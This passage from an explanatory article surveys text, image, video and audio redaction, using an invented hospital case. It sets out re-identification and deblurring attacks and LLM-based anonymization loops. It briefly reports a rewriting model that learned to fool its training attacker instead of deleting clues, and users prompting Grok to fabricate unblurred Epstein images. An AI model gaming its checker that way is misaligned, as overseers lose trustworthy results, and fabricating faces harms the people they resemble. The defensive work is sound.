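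Every person sought in the LinkedIn test had a matching account, so its results are closer to the favorable case. Lermen and colleagues used Reddit accounts that they had split in two to examine the harder case, where some people have no match. They calculated that even if only one search in 10,000 had a true match, a strict enough cutoff could keep 90% of the accepted matches correct. The method would then find about 9% of the people who could be matched. An attacker can avoid most false matches by accepting fewer identifications, but some may carelessly publish every name the program suggests.

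Even a correctly recovered name can mislead people about why it was in the file. A US lawmaker, with no reported use of AI, made public six names that the Justice Department had redacted from its Epstein files. The department later said that some of the men had no ties to Epstein, according to CBS News' *Khanna names 6 men who he says were redacted from Epstein files*.

The person most likely to be wrongly matched to Hoyt's letter is another veterinarian whose clinic burned in February. If an agent named her, her clients might believe she had a drinking problem, and she would have no record of her own to disprove it. The hospital could say the letter was about someone else, but that would rule out one candidate and help readers identify Joan Tarrant.

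## Rewriting text so that AI cannot infer the secret

To keep an AI agent from identifying Joan Tarrant by the facts left in the letter, the hospital has to remove or change some of those facts too. Each change makes the letter less reliable for its readers.

### From masking to summaries

The table shows six defenses against inference, from the lightest to the heaviest, applied to one sentence of Dr. Hoyt's letter.

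| Defense | What the release might contain | What a reader can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Mask more | [NAME] is the only [JOB] in [TOWN] and has not worked since [EVENT]. | Every visible word |
| Generalize | The patient works with animals in a small town and has not worked since an incident there. | Every statement, though the details are vague |
| Substitute false details | Mrs. Ellis is the only dentist in Marlow Creek and has not worked since the flood at her office. | The general situation, but no particular detail |
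| Rewrite with a model | The patient, a rural professional, stopped working after a sudden loss. | The gist, if the model made no mistakes |
| Add random noise | Mrs. Harper is the old teacher in Scott's River and has not slept since the smoke at her school. | Perhaps some patterns across many letters |
| Publish a summary | Of 40 patients, 12 had stopped working after a sudden loss. | The totals, if the hospital counted correctly |

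Masking does the least damage to the letter as evidence. A reader can quote every visible word as Hoyt's and see where words are missing, and anyone with the original can check that nothing else changed. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024) developed an influential rewriting method in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, but they accept that masking suits legal documents and patient records, where a publisher may have to ensure that the rest of the text is unchanged.

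Generalizing keeps the text true. If the hospital puts the new words in square brackets, as in "[a small town]", readers also know that Hoyt didn't write them. But the hospital has to consider the facts together. Many small towns have only one veterinarian, but very few of them also had a veterinary clinic burn down in February.

Substitution puts false statements into the record, so a researcher counting occupations would count a dentist who does not exist. The hospital can warn readers that some details are false, but if it marks each false detail, any real detail it failed to replace will stand out.

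A model can introduce unintended errors when it rewrites text. Jeon and colleagues checked rewrites by GPT-4.1 and found that 150 of 4,460 statements (3.36%) had no support in the original texts. Summaries of many letters hide individuals better, but readers cannot check them against the letters. Summaries can also leak information. Pham and colleagues found unusual names in Clio's summaries.

### A loop that attacks its own draft

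The method that Staab and colleagues developed uses one language model to attack the text and another to repair it:

1. The publisher lists the facts to protect, such as age, job and town.
2. The attacking model reads the current text, guesses each fact and cites the words behind each guess.
3. If it cannot infer any of the facts, or the loop has reached its limit of rounds, the loop stops.
4. Otherwise, the editing model removes or generalizes the cited words, and the loop returns to step 2.

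Neither model sees earlier versions, so the attacker has only what a reader of the latest draft would have.

Here are two rounds on an invented passage from another of Hoyt's letters. The protected fact is the patient's job.

| Version | Text | Attacker's guess | Clues cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | She has not worked since the fire at her clinic in February. She still dreams about the dogs in the kennels, and her hands shake when she picks up a syringe. | Veterinarian, almost certain | "clinic", "dogs in the kennels", "syringe" |
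| After round 1 | She has not worked since a fire at her workplace in February. She still dreams about the animals, and her hands shake when she does delicate work. | Veterinarian, fairly likely | "the animals", "delicate work" |
| After round 2 | She has not worked since a fire at her workplace in February. She still has bad dreams, and her hands shake. | None | None |

The rewrite hides her job but changes the medical meaning. It no longer mentions that her hands shook when she picked up a syringe, only that they shake, so a doctor who knows that she drinks might take the shaking for a sign of alcohol withdrawal. The fire is also still in the text, and a web search could still find her. The loop stopped anyway because nobody had put her identity on the list of protected facts.

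*AgentStealth* (2025) gives a similar example of a writer who mentions traveling with "my husband". The first rewrite changed this to "a partner", but the attacker could still tell that the writer was in a relationship. A second rewrite removed subtler hints, such as possessive wording, and left the attacker unsure.

Staab and colleagues tested their loop on comments by 426 Reddit users. GPT-4 correctly inferred 86.7% of the users' personal attributes from the original comments and 66.3% from comments masked by a commercial Microsoft tool. When GPT-4 also ran the loop, it correctly inferred 45.3% after three rounds and 41.6% after five. Without the attacker's clues, GPT-4 protected the comments less well after five rounds of rewriting than it did after two rounds with them.

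The remaining 41.6% overstates the danger somewhat. After three rounds, GPT-4 could still infer 46.1% of countries but only 1.3% of cities, and knowing someone's country does little to identify them. Some correct guesses came from stereotypes, such as that someone who wrote about lipstick was a woman.

Fifty people rated the loop's rewrites and the masking tool's versions of synthetic comments on a scale from 0 to 1. The rewrites scored 0.89 for readability and 0.73 for preserving the meaning, while the masked versions scored 0.38 and 0.47. The raters were judging whether the text was good enough for an online conversation, a much lower standard than a medical record has to meet.

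### What later versions changed

Several later methods give the editing model better directions. In *Robust Utility-Preserving Text Anonymization Based on Large Language Models* (2024), the attacking model makes a guess, receives the true answer and, if the guess was right, lists the words that should become more general. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) also measures which words the attacking model gave the most weight. *IncogniText* (2024) rewrites the text to lead the attacker to a chosen false answer, such as a different income.

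Other researchers try to run the loop on a hospital's own computers. In *Look Twice before You Leap*, Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found that small local models can ruin the text. The attacker hallucinates clues, the editor removes harmless details in response, and after several rounds only a bland summary remains. The researchers added a third step that checks each guess against the text and discards baseless ones. The loop stops when no valid guess remains.

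*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* introduces AURA, a system that deals with the problem of the fire. A model with web search first reads the document and adds to the list any other facts that might identify this particular person. AURA then runs Staab and colleagues' loop, but only to find which passages the loop changes. It masks those passages in the original, generates several possible replacements, and chooses the set that leaks least, breaking ties in favor of the set that keeps more useful information.

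Only the masked passages change, so a hospital could mark the edits in the released letter, or stop after masking and have an employee write the replacements.

### RedacBench

RedacBench, by Jeon and colleagues, is the fullest comparison of masking and rewriting under written rules. Its 514 texts include 342 emails from the energy company Enron, 136 emails from Hillary Clinton's time as secretary of state and 36 student essays. Its 187 policies range from keeping instructors' names confidential to protecting all strategic business information.

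The researchers broke the texts into 8,053 propositions, which are the smallest separate facts that a reader could learn or infer. If someone attended a company's meeting, for example, one proposition might be that the person works there. A language model drafted the propositions and policies and labeled which propositions each policy made sensitive. Two people, one of them an author of the benchmark, then corrected its work. Each redacted text gets two scores:

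Security = sensitive propositions removed ÷ all sensitive propositions

Utility = harmless propositions kept ÷ all harmless propositions

Suppose Hoyt's letter contained five sensitive propositions and seven harmless ones. A rewrite that removed four of the five and kept three of the seven would score 80% for security and 43% for utility.

Jeon and colleagues tested 11 models. To rewrite a text, a model listed everything that broke the policy and then replaced it with more general wording. The table shows some of the results, along with two versions that the researchers redacted by hand.

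| Redactor | Security | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Masking, lowest security (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) | 35.9% | 85.1% |
| Masking, highest security (Qwen3-4B) | 51.6% | 72.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, two rounds of rewriting | 68.5% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5, two rounds of rewriting | 77.1% | 45.6% |
| GPT-5 mini, two rounds of rewriting | 80.9% | 37.6% |
| By hand, light redaction | 62.8% | 85.2% |
| By hand, heavy redaction | 72.6% | 57.5% |

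GPT-5 mini removed more sensitive information than any other model but lost almost two-thirds of the harmless facts. The researchers' light redaction by hand kept as many harmless facts as the gentlest masking and removed far more of the sensitive ones, so the models lost more harmless facts than necessary. But the researchers knew their own benchmark well, and an ordinary clerk might not do as well. All 11 models date from 2025, and current ones may do better.

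Rewriting removed harmless facts from a sample Enron email. The email recommended an employee for an award because she had worked seven days a week for about two months, often arriving before 4 a.m. After one round, GPT-4.1-mini had reduced this to "exceptional dedication". By the third round, a note to one man named Bob had become a note to "the leadership". Even when told to mask text, the model reworded some passages, changing a pipeline explosion to "significant events". A publisher that needs the author's exact words therefore has to compare the output with the original, whatever the model's instructions were.

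Splitting a document can also weaken the redaction. When GPT-4.1-nano received each text in pieces, its security score fell from 64.1% to 55.2%, because some facts revealed the secret only when combined with a later passage.

GPT-4.1-mini also scored the rewrites by judging whether a reader could still infer each proposition. It wrongly rejected 1.45% of the propositions when given the original texts, and wrongly accepted 2.62% when given texts from which the researchers had removed the evidence. These tests were easy because the evidence was either all present or all gone, whereas a rewrite often leaves a vaguer version of a fact.

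The scores for redacted texts depended heavily on which model judged them. When GPT-5 judged the texts that GPT-4.1 had masked, security rose from 36.4% to 86.6% and utility fell from 82.0% to 36.8%. Jeon and colleagues think the larger models were too strict about what a reader could infer. Every judge ranked the methods in the same order, so the benchmark is useful for comparing them. But a security score of 80.9% does not mean that a real reader would recover only 19.1% of the secrets.

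### Hiding in plain sight

Realistic false names can also protect real ones that the redactor missed, a technique researchers call hiding in plain sight. If the redactor replaces the names it finds with [NAME], a missed "Tarrant" is obviously real. If it replaces them with names such as "Ellis" and "Marsh", a reader cannot easily tell that "Tarrant" is the real one.

Four people searched 200 documents treated this way for real identifiers. On average, they found 26.8% of them, and only about 37% of their guesses were right. *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers* similarly reports that human readers overlook about 70% of the identifiers that redaction missed.

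*The machine giveth and the machine taketh away* (Carrell, Cronkite and colleagues, 2019) tests a stronger attack, in which the attacker trains an imitation of the hospital's detector on the released notes. The imitation tends to miss the same kinds of identifiers as the original, so a name it doesn't mark is probably real. The attack exposed about two-thirds of the identifiers that the hospital's detector had missed.

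Suppose a hospital's detector has 96% recall, which leaves 4% of identifiers in the notes. At the rates in these tests, human readers would pick out about 1.1% of all identifiers, and the imitation detector about 2.7%. Hiding in plain sight reduces the harm from missed names, but it does not help when the reader already knows the patient, as a neighbor who sees "Tarrant" in the letter would.

The false names also have to be convincing. Stanford's medical school applies the method after running its TiDE detector, and *The Stanford Medicine data science ecosystem for clinical and translational research* reports that the replacements matched a person's gender but not ethnicity. A real name that fits the patient's recorded ethnicity might stand out among false ones that do not.

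Using the same false name throughout a record makes it easier to follow, but also makes any real name the program misses easier to spot. If the program changes "Joan Tarrant" to "Ellen Marsh" but misses "Mrs. Tarrant" in the next sentence, the mismatch reveals the real surname. Changing the false name at every mention would hide the mistake, but readers would no longer know how many people the record was about.

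### Adding noise to text

Of these defenses, only differential privacy mathematically guarantees a limit on how much any output can depend on the protected data. Programs commonly apply it to text one word at a time. They convert each word into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, add random noise, and replace the word with the one closest to the result. A little noise might change "veterinarian" to "doctor", while a lot could change it to almost anything.

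A smaller ε means more noise and a stronger guarantee. In the standard form, changing the original word changes the chance of printing any given word by a factor of at most e^ε. That factor is about 2.7 when ε is 1 and about 22,000 when ε is 10. These limits apply to one word, and the guarantee for a whole letter is weaker.

In *Differentially Private De-identification of Dutch Clinical Notes*, Miranda, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested two such methods on 102 notes from intensive care patients, with ε between 8 and 1,024. They applied noise alone, after a trained recognizer had masked the notes, and after a language model had masked them. Only noise after language-model masking kept the share of leaked identifiers below 10%. Noise alone leaked the most, because many names survived unchanged at high values of ε.

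The noise also ruined much of the medical content. The researchers trained programs on the treated notes to tell drugs from disorders and to recognize when a drug had caused a disorder. After masking by a language model alone, the programs had F1 scores of 0.97 on the first task and 0.59 on the second. With noise added to the masked notes, the best scores were 0.45 and 0.33. At the lowest values of ε, fewer than ten labeled links between drugs and disorders survived, too few to train the second program.

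*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* compared noise with the other defenses on the 53 Anthropic interviews that Li's attack had exposed. Three AI agents with web search attacked each version. The last column shows how many links the agents could still recover between a fact about the interviewee and something the interviewee said.

| Defense | Interviews re-identified, out of 53 | Information kept |
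|---|---|---|
| Masking by a recognizer | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, brief instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Staab and colleagues' loop | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, with a list tailored to each person | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Noise, ε = 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Noise, ε = 140 | 4–10 | 59.3% |

At ε = 10, nobody was identifiable but the text was useless, even though the formal limit still allowed output probabilities to differ by a factor of 22,000 for each word. At ε = 140, the formal guarantee offered almost no protection, and AURA kept more information with similar or better protection. With only 53 interviews, small differences between the methods could be due to chance.

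Attackers may also be able to undo some of the noise. The AURA paper cites Tong and colleagues' *On the Vulnerability of Text Sanitization* (2025) for attacks that reconstruct the original text. The words in a sentence depend on one another, so a model given "the smoke at her school" after a mention of burned equipment might infer that there was a fire. The mathematical guarantee still holds under such attacks, but it permits a lot of leakage when ε is large.

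### When a different model attacks

The main objection to the adversarial loop is that it stops when one model fails to infer the secret, even though another model may succeed. Staab and colleagues acknowledge that the protection depends on how strong the attacker is.

Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026) observed this problem in *GRASP* while training a small model to rewrite text. In one version, they penalized the model only when the attacker guessed correctly. The model learned to keep the revealing clue and disguise it just enough to mislead that attacker. On a difficult set of texts, a stronger attacker then inferred 43.0% of the personal attributes. When they instead penalized any confident guess, right or wrong, the model had to delete the clue, and the figure fell to 37.7%. The version that disguised clues also kept more of the text's usefulness, so part of the gap may reflect lighter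 editing.

False details have the same weakness. Wen and Li replaced identifying facts in 143 synthetic interviews with plausible false ones, which cut the attackers' average success rate from 75.1% to 34.2%. Some attackers flagged the false details as contradicting the rest of the interview, treated them as transcription errors and still named the right person. For 99 of the 143 interviews, at least one attacker still succeeded.

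Deleting well-chosen passages worked about as well without adding anything false. Wen and Li trained a small model on records of earlier attacks to find the passages that had exposed people. Deleting those passages lowered the attackers' success rate to 35.1%, while paraphrasing them lowered it only to 48.4%. The attackers that produced the training records were also used in the final test, so a new attacker might do better.

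AURA's results are more reassuring. In two versions, one model listed the identifying facts and three other models later attacked the text, identifying at most seven of the 53 people. However, those three models came from roughly the same period, and a released letter also has to withstand attacks from later models.

Jeon and colleagues found that more rounds of rewriting can partly make up for a weaker model. GPT-4.1-mini with seven rounds slightly outperformed GPT-5 with two. This is weak evidence because GPT-4.1-mini was also the judge, so the result shows that the model could remove what it could detect, but a stronger attacker might have found more. Repetition also requires a reasonably capable model. GPT-4.1-nano's security score fell from 64.1% to 61.7% in its second round.

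Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh provide a better test, because their final attacker was a different and stronger model. On ordinary comments, the attacker could infer 62.0% of attributes before rewriting and 19.5% after their trained small model rewrote the text with up to five rounds of self-criticism. A loop that used the larger Claude Haiku 4.5 lowered the share only to 36.5%. But the small model's rewrites scored 0.42 out of 1 for preserving the original meaning, compared with 0.76 for Claude's. The test also covered only eight attributes, such as age and occupation, and did not include a search for the person's name.

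## Redacting photographs, video and sound

Suppose the hospital filmed Joan Tarrant's appointment with Dr. Weems and wants to show ten seconds of it to medical students. The clip shows her face, a tattoo on her wrist and a computer screen with her record on it. Dr. Weems greets her by name, and she answers in her own voice. The hospital has to cover, replace or cut each of these.

### What fill, blur and pixelation leave

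A digital picture is a grid of pixels, each with a number for its brightness (or three numbers in a color picture). The table shows what three common tools do to a row of six pixels, where 0 is black and 255 is white.

| Version | Brightness of the six pixels |
|---|---|
| Original | 40, 60, 200, 240, 80, 40 |
| Solid fill | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Pixelation, in blocks of three | 100, 100, 100, 120, 120, 120 |
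| Blur | 45, 90, 175, 190, 110, 50 |

A solid fill leaves nothing of the original pixels. Pixelation replaces every pixel in a block with the block's average, so it reduces a row of six pixels split into two blocks to two numbers. Many different rows have the same two averages, and nobody can tell from the averages alone which row was the original.

Blurring mixes each pixel with its neighbors. Here each new value is half the old pixel plus a quarter of the pixel on either side, and a pixel at the end of the row uses its own value in place of the missing neighbor's. The row looks smoother but still contains six different numbers. Anyone who knows the formula can solve six equations for the six original values and recover the row exactly.

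Real blurring programs round their results, which rules out an exact solution. *Privacy Blur* (Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that approximates the original instead. It starts with random noise, blurs it with the same code that produced the released picture, compares the two blurred pictures and adjusts the noise to reduce the difference, repeating this for 5,000 rounds. The paper also measures how well ordinary text-recognition software could read license plates and house numbers before and after the attack.

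| Method | Plate characters read, before → after | House-number digits read, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Light blur | 35% → 88% | 57% → 84% |
| Heavy blur | 26% → 60% | 30% → 55% |
| Pixelation into 4 × 4 blocks | 25% → 25% | 26% → 26% |
| Pixelation into 2 × 2 blocks | 23% → 23% | 20% → 20% |

The plate software got 22% of characters right even when a single flat color covered the whole plate, so it got almost no information from the pixelated plates. The blur results are close to a worst case, because the attacker knew the exact blurring code, its settings and the area it covered. Some publishers release that code with their pictures. The researchers did not try to recognize restored faces because they feared violating real people's privacy.

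Blur has only a small advantage over black squares in keeping photographs useful for training AI, though people often prefer it because it looks better and is supposed to preserve a picture's usefulness. Mahloujifar and colleagues trained an image classifier on photographs with the faces hidden. It was 75.0% accurate with blurred faces and 75.1% with black squares, compared with 75.9% for untouched photographs. Black squares hurt performance slightly more than blur when the task was to identify people's poses.

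### Guessing a pixelated number

Pixelation fails when an attacker can list everything that might be underneath. Suppose someone posts a screenshot of Dr. Hoyt's letter and pixelates the last four digits of the telephone number, 0142. There are only 10,000 possibilities. An attacker can type each one in the same font, pixelate it with the same grid and compare the result with the screenshot. With one block per digit, the comparison might look like this (the brightness values are invented):

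| Number | Brightness of the four blocks | Total difference |
|---|---|---|
| In the screenshot | 171, 203, 188, 176 | |
| 0142 | 171, 203, 188, 176 | 0 |
| 0143 | 171, 203, 188, 181 | 5 |
| 8142 | 158, 203, 188, 176 | 13 |

At 1,000 candidates a second, the search takes ten seconds. A longer number adds little protection, because changing the last digit changes only the last block. The attacker can solve each digit separately, which takes 40 comparisons for four digits and 160 for sixteen. A block that covers a whole digit may look the same for a 6 and a 9, since they use about the same amount of ink, but smaller blocks will usually differ.

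The idea dates from at least 2007. *On the (In)effectiveness of Mosaicing and Blurring as Tools for Document Redaction* (Hill, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) improved on it with a statistical model borrowed from speech recognition, which also learns which characters tend to follow each other. The model recovered seven-digit account numbers, an email address in a screenshot and whole English sentences. Even when the blocks were as large as the font size, its output scored 91% to 96% when matched against the original sentences. The model still worked on heavily compressed images, where the simple comparison failed.

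The attacker first has to work out the font, the block size and where the grid starts. Hill and colleagues often spent most of their time on the grid, because accuracy fell quickly if they misplaced it by even one pixel. They recommend covering any text that matters with a solid bar or, better still, replacing it with a placeholder in the source document before making the picture. ITPro's *Only ever use black bars to redact text, warns security researcher* reports the same advice from a researcher who took up a public challenge to read a pixelated image. He added that the bar has to go on the image itself, not on the text in a Word file.

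### Recognizing an obscured face

An attacker may have a list of people who could be in a photograph, which makes a pixelated or blurred face easier to identify. In *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning*, McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov (2016) pixelated photographs of 530 celebrities and trained a neural network to match the faces to names. On new photographs, each reduced to 14 × 14 blocks, the network picked the right celebrity 57% of the time. Random guessing would have succeeded 0.2% of the time, and the same kind of network managed only 75% on the untouched photographs. A second network, choosing among 40 people, correctly named 58% of faces that YouTube's own tool had blurred. The researchers could not identify any of those faces by eye.

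*FairDeFace* (Moosavi Khorzooghi, Thota and colleagues, 2025) appears to contradict McPherson and colleagues. It also gave its attacker pixelated examples of each suspect, but the attacker failed to identify 96% to 99% of pixelated faces. The difference probably comes from the attack. McPherson and colleagues trained their whole network on pixelated faces, with about 115 photographs of each person. *FairDeFace* used a standard face recognizer, which was not designed for pixelated faces, and had no more than 25 photographs of each person. Its result suggests that a casual attacker with off-the-shelf software will usually fail, but someone with hundreds of photographs of a few suspects might succeed.

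The evidence is worse for blurred faces. *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Aufschläger, Folz and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a program matched 95.9% of blurred celebrity portraits to the right person.

Face recognition can identify people whose faces were left uncovered, without any image restoration. *We identified more than 400 people in photos from the Epstein files* (Lee, 2026) describes a public website, built with face recognition, that links people who appear in the Justice Department's photographs. About 170 of them had not featured in earlier reporting.

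### Replacement faces

Newer tools replace a face with a realistic invented one, keeping the pose, expression and gaze. The hospital might want this for a training film, since students need to see how a patient reacts. But the new face may contain faint traces of the old one.

Rosberg, Štruc and colleagues (2026, *HYDRO*) tested this by training an attacking model on pairs of original and replaced faces, which an attacker could collect by running photographs through the same tool. The model learned to turn replaced faces back into something close to the originals. For five tools that edit the original face directly, standard face recognizers then matched the restored face to the right person in 72% to 100% of cases, on average. The same recognizers had rarely matched the replaced faces from these kinds of tools before the attack, so a test without the attack would have missed the problem.

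HYDRO, the researchers' own tool, adds random noise to the replacement face and then uses another model to clean up the picture. This destroys most of the traces, and the attack succeeded only 2% to 8% of the time. The people who built HYDRO also built the attack, so an outsider's attack might succeed more often. Tools that remove the face completely and draw a new one in its place avoid the problem because the drawing model never receives the original, but they preserve less of the person's expression.

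Some tools let someone with a secret key restore the face later. With the method in *Secure and reversible face anonymization with diffusion models* (2025), face recognition systems matched 39% to 71% of the restored faces to the original person. A reversible tool may suit a police force that needs the original as evidence, but a hospital publishing a film should choose an irreversible one.

It is hard to choose the right tool because developers test their tools in different ways. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Private is Private?*, reviewed more than 100 papers on hiding faces and counted over 60 datasets and 20 measures of success. Tools score higher on their own benchmark if they preserve tiny changes in skin color, which software can use to measure a person's heart rate. A telehealth service might want to keep that signal, but in Joan Tarrant's film it would be another medical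 fact to remove.

### Restoring a face or inventing one

An AI image generator can always produce a sharp face from a blurred one, but whether the face belongs to the person in the photograph depends on how much information the redaction left. A light blur may leave much of the detail. With coarse pixelation, thousands of different faces would produce the same blocks. A solid fill leaves only the hair, body and setting, so the generator produces the kind of face that usually appears with them.

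One way to check a restored face is to obscure it as the original was obscured and compare the result with the released image. If the two don't match, the restoration is wrong, but a match proves little because an invented face can also produce the same blocks. Another check is to run the generator several times, since a face that changes with each attempt cannot have come from the photograph.

General-purpose AI models have no special ability to see through blur. *Telling Is Not Seeing* (2026) compared such models with people at naming objects in blurred photographs, and no model could handle more blur than the people could. The test used everyday objects, not faces, and didn't include programs built to reverse a particular blur.

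In early 2026, many users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to "unblur" children in photographs from the Epstein files or to remove the black boxes over their faces, though Grok had no way to recover the real faces. The investigative group Bellingcat documented the requests, and the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harm involving AI, has an entry for them dated January 30. Landymore, in *Creeps Are Using Grok to Unblur Children's Faces in the Epstein Files*, reports that a simple search found at least 20 different photographs that users had tried to unredact. The German broadcaster DW found one such request with more than 17.6 million views. In CTV News' *'X' users asking Grok to unblur, fabricate images related to Epstein* (2026), Bellingcat's research director says users also had Grok create fake pictures.

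Where a black box had replaced the pixels, any face that Grok drew was invented. This protects the person under the box from being recognized, but the invented face can harm someone else. If it is realistic, it will resemble some real people, and viewers who mistake it for a restoration may go looking for them.

### What the rest of the picture reveals

Covering a face does not hide who someone is if the rest of the picture identifies them. Mahloujifar and colleagues give the example of a soccer player whose shirt shows the team and number. Joan Tarrant's tattoo would identify her to anyone in Cobb's Ferry who has seen it. Her face might also be reflected in a window or a switched-off screen behind her.

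Clothing and build can link two pictures of the same person even when neither shows a usable face. Aufschläger and colleagues tested this with photographs of 700 people. Given one picture of a person, a matching program ranked several thousand other pictures by similarity, and its first choice was right 62.4% of the time. After an AI system redrew each person in the same pose with randomly chosen clothing colors, the figure fell to 16.9%, which is still far above chance.

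Buildings, road markings and plants can show where someone took a photograph. Aufschläger and colleagues cite tests of o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, on ordinary users' photographs. It named the right metropolitan area 99% of the time, and half of its best guesses were within 5.46 kilometers of the true location. On a subset of photographs of people at private homes, where o3 could also search the web and enlarge parts of the picture, half its guesses were within 1.09 kilometers. Newer models are probably more precise. An error of one kilometer leaves thousands of possible homes in a city, but in a small town it may leave only a few streets, and an attacker can compare the photograph with pictures of those streets taken from the road.

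A photograph's file may also record where it was taken, so nobody has to infer the location. Cameras and phones can store the place, the time and the device model alongside the picture, as well as a small preview. If an editor covers a face in the main picture but does not update the preview, the face remains visible there. Cropping can also leave the removed part in the file. Word processors and presentation programs may only hide the cropped area so that the user can restore it later. An image editor can write the smaller picture over the start of the old file without deleting the rest.

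Compression can leave subtler traces. The common JPEG format processes a picture in squares of 8 × 8 pixels, so each pixel slightly affects the others in its square. If a black box is added to an already compressed picture and covers only half of a square, the visible half may still hold information about the hidden half. Hill and colleagues cite work that found such traces around redacted text. Drawing the box slightly larger than needed avoids the problem.

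### Video

A video redaction program usually runs a detector on each frame to find faces, license plates and screens, then covers them. Even a very good detector will probably miss something in a short clip. At 30 frames a second, the hospital's ten-second film has 300 frames. If the detector finds Joan Tarrant's face in 99% of frames and the misses are independent, the chance of at least one exposed frame is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. A viewer could pause the film on that frame and see her face. To reduce the chance to 5%, the detector would need to find her face in about 99.98% of frames. At 99%, an hour of footage would have about 1,080 exposed frames.

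Tracking fills many of these gaps by following each face from one frame to the next and estimating its position when the detector misses it. If a face is 400 pixels from the left edge in frame 100 and 430 pixels in frame 103, the program can cover it at 410 and 420 in the frames between. Running the tracker backward as well covers the face in frames before its first detection, such as when someone enters in profile and then turns toward the camera.

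Misses tend to cluster because neighboring frames are nearly identical. A detector that fails when Joan Tarrant looks down will probably keep failing until she looks up. As with missed identifiers in hospital notes, fewer clips leak than if the misses were scattered, but each leaking clip exposes more. Tracking works worst on these long gaps because the face may change direction while it goes undetected. A tracker can also jump to the wrong person when two people cross, and it has to start again after every cut.

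A detector marks something only when its confidence reaches a set threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more but also draws more needless boxes. Aufschläger and colleagues used a threshold of 0.25 for people but only 0.05 for license plates, which are small and easy to miss. Their system then blurred the plates, a method that Mahloujifar and colleagues partly reversed. A solid fill would have better protected the extra plates caught by the lower threshold. Screens need the same care as plates, since their text may be readable only in the few frames when the camera is close.

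Video also weakens pixelation. In the row of six pixels above, the blocks showed averages of 100 and 120. If the face shifts by one pixel in the next frame, a block may cover the second, third and fourth pixels, whose average is 167. Comparing the two frames shows that the fourth pixel is about 200 brighter than the first, which neither frame shows alone. Each further shift adds more information. Hill and colleagues cite researchers who recovered pixelated faces this way from video in which people barely moved. McPherson and colleagues cite a study in which human viewers also recognized obscured celebrities more often in film clips than in still pictures.

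These weaknesses matter for the police, who commonly blur or pixelate bystanders and officers, according to *Robustness Analysis of Face Obscuration* (2019). The experiments above used still pictures or separate frames, so they don't measure how often a department's body-camera footage exposes people. Body cameras shake, record in the dark and film people at odd angles. To measure its own exposure rate, a department would have to take a sample of its redacted videos and count the frames that still expose someone.

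### Sound

To remove "Mrs. Tarrant" from the film, the hospital has to delete the sound of the name and put a tone or silence in its place. If it only adds a tone over the speech, the name is still in the recording, like live text under a black rectangle in a PDF, and software can filter out a steady tone. The name may also remain in a second audio track, in the captions or in the movement of Dr. Weems's lips.

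A bleep that lasts as long as the name it covers reveals the name's rough length, just as a gap on a page does. Small clues like this can add up. Hill and colleagues mention research that recovered spoken words from encrypted internet calls using only the sizes of the data packets. The hospital can use a bleep of the same length for every name and cut the surrounding sound to fit.

Disguising Joan Tarrant's voice is harder than removing a name. Speaker-recognition software converts a recording into a list of numbers that describes the voice, then compares it with lists from known speakers. Television news programmes often disguise a voice by raising or lowering its pitch by a fixed ratio, but an attacker can shift it back. Trying every ratio from half to double in steps of 1% takes about 140 attempts, and someone who knows her can listen for the one that sounds like her.

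Newer programs have a synthetic voice speak the same words. As with faces, test results depend on the attacker. A recognizer trained on ordinary speech may fail completely, while one trained on speech from the same disguise program can learn to use the traces of the original voice that remain. The VoicePrivacy Challenge, a research competition begun in 2020, tests disguises against both kinds, and the second does much better. A new voice may also keep the speaker's accent, pace and pauses, and it always keeps the speaker's choice of words. Having an actor read an edited script removes most of these clues, and a written transcript removes all of them except the words.

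### A procedure for the hospital's film

The hospital could prepare the film in this order:

1. Decide whether the students need moving pictures and her real voice. If a transcript or an actor would do, use that instead.
2. Work on a copy, and list everything that could identify her, including the tattoo, clothing, reflections, the screen, the view from the window and spoken names.
3. Cut any scene that the lesson does not need.
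4. Run the detectors with a low threshold and track every face, plate and screen both forward and backward. Cover the gaps between detections, and extend each cover for several frames before and after.
5. Use solid fills slightly larger than the object. If the students need to see her expression, use a tool that removes her face before drawing a new one, and test it with an attacker trained on its output.
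6. Delete spoken names from every audio track and caption, and replace them with bleeps of equal length. Replace her voice rather than shifting its pitch.
7. Export the result as a new file, without the old metadata, previews, hidden tracks or editing history.
8. Open the new file and step through it frame by frame wherever the detector lost a face or a new scene began. Then give several frames to an AI model with web search and ask it where the film was made and who is in it.

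## Human review, and what the Epstein files release showed

The usual safeguard against a redaction program's mistakes is to have a person check its work. How well this works depends on how much of the text the reviewer reads and whether they see the program's marks first.

### Ways to divide the work

Suppose Dr. Hoyt's hospital has 100 letters that contain 1,000 identifiers. Its program masks 960 of the identifiers, misses 40 and needlessly masks 130 other passages. An employee could approve or reject each of the program's redactions before release. The hospital could instead release the program's version and have the employee read only a sample of the letters. Or the employee could redact unmarked copies without seeing the program's redactions, and the hospital could mask whatever either of them found.

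| What the employee does | Identifiers still exposed |
|---|---|
| Checks only the program's marks | 40 |
| Checks the marks, reads everything else and finds half of what the program missed | 20 |
| Reads 10 of the 100 letters and corrects them perfectly | about 36 |
| Redacts clean copies separately | about 5 |

The figure in the last row holds if the employee alone finds 87% of identifiers and her misses are independent of the program's. She would then overlook 13% of the 40 that the program missed. If both overlook the same things, such as an unfamiliar building name, more will remain.

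Working separately also takes the most time. The employee has to read every letter in full, and the result includes both sets of needless redactions unless someone settles the differences. Sampling is quick but fixes very little by itself. It mainly helps the hospital judge whether the other 90 letters are fit to release.

### Omissions and wrong marks

A reviewer can easily judge whether a mark is wrong, but has to read every line as if the program had never run to find text it failed to mark.

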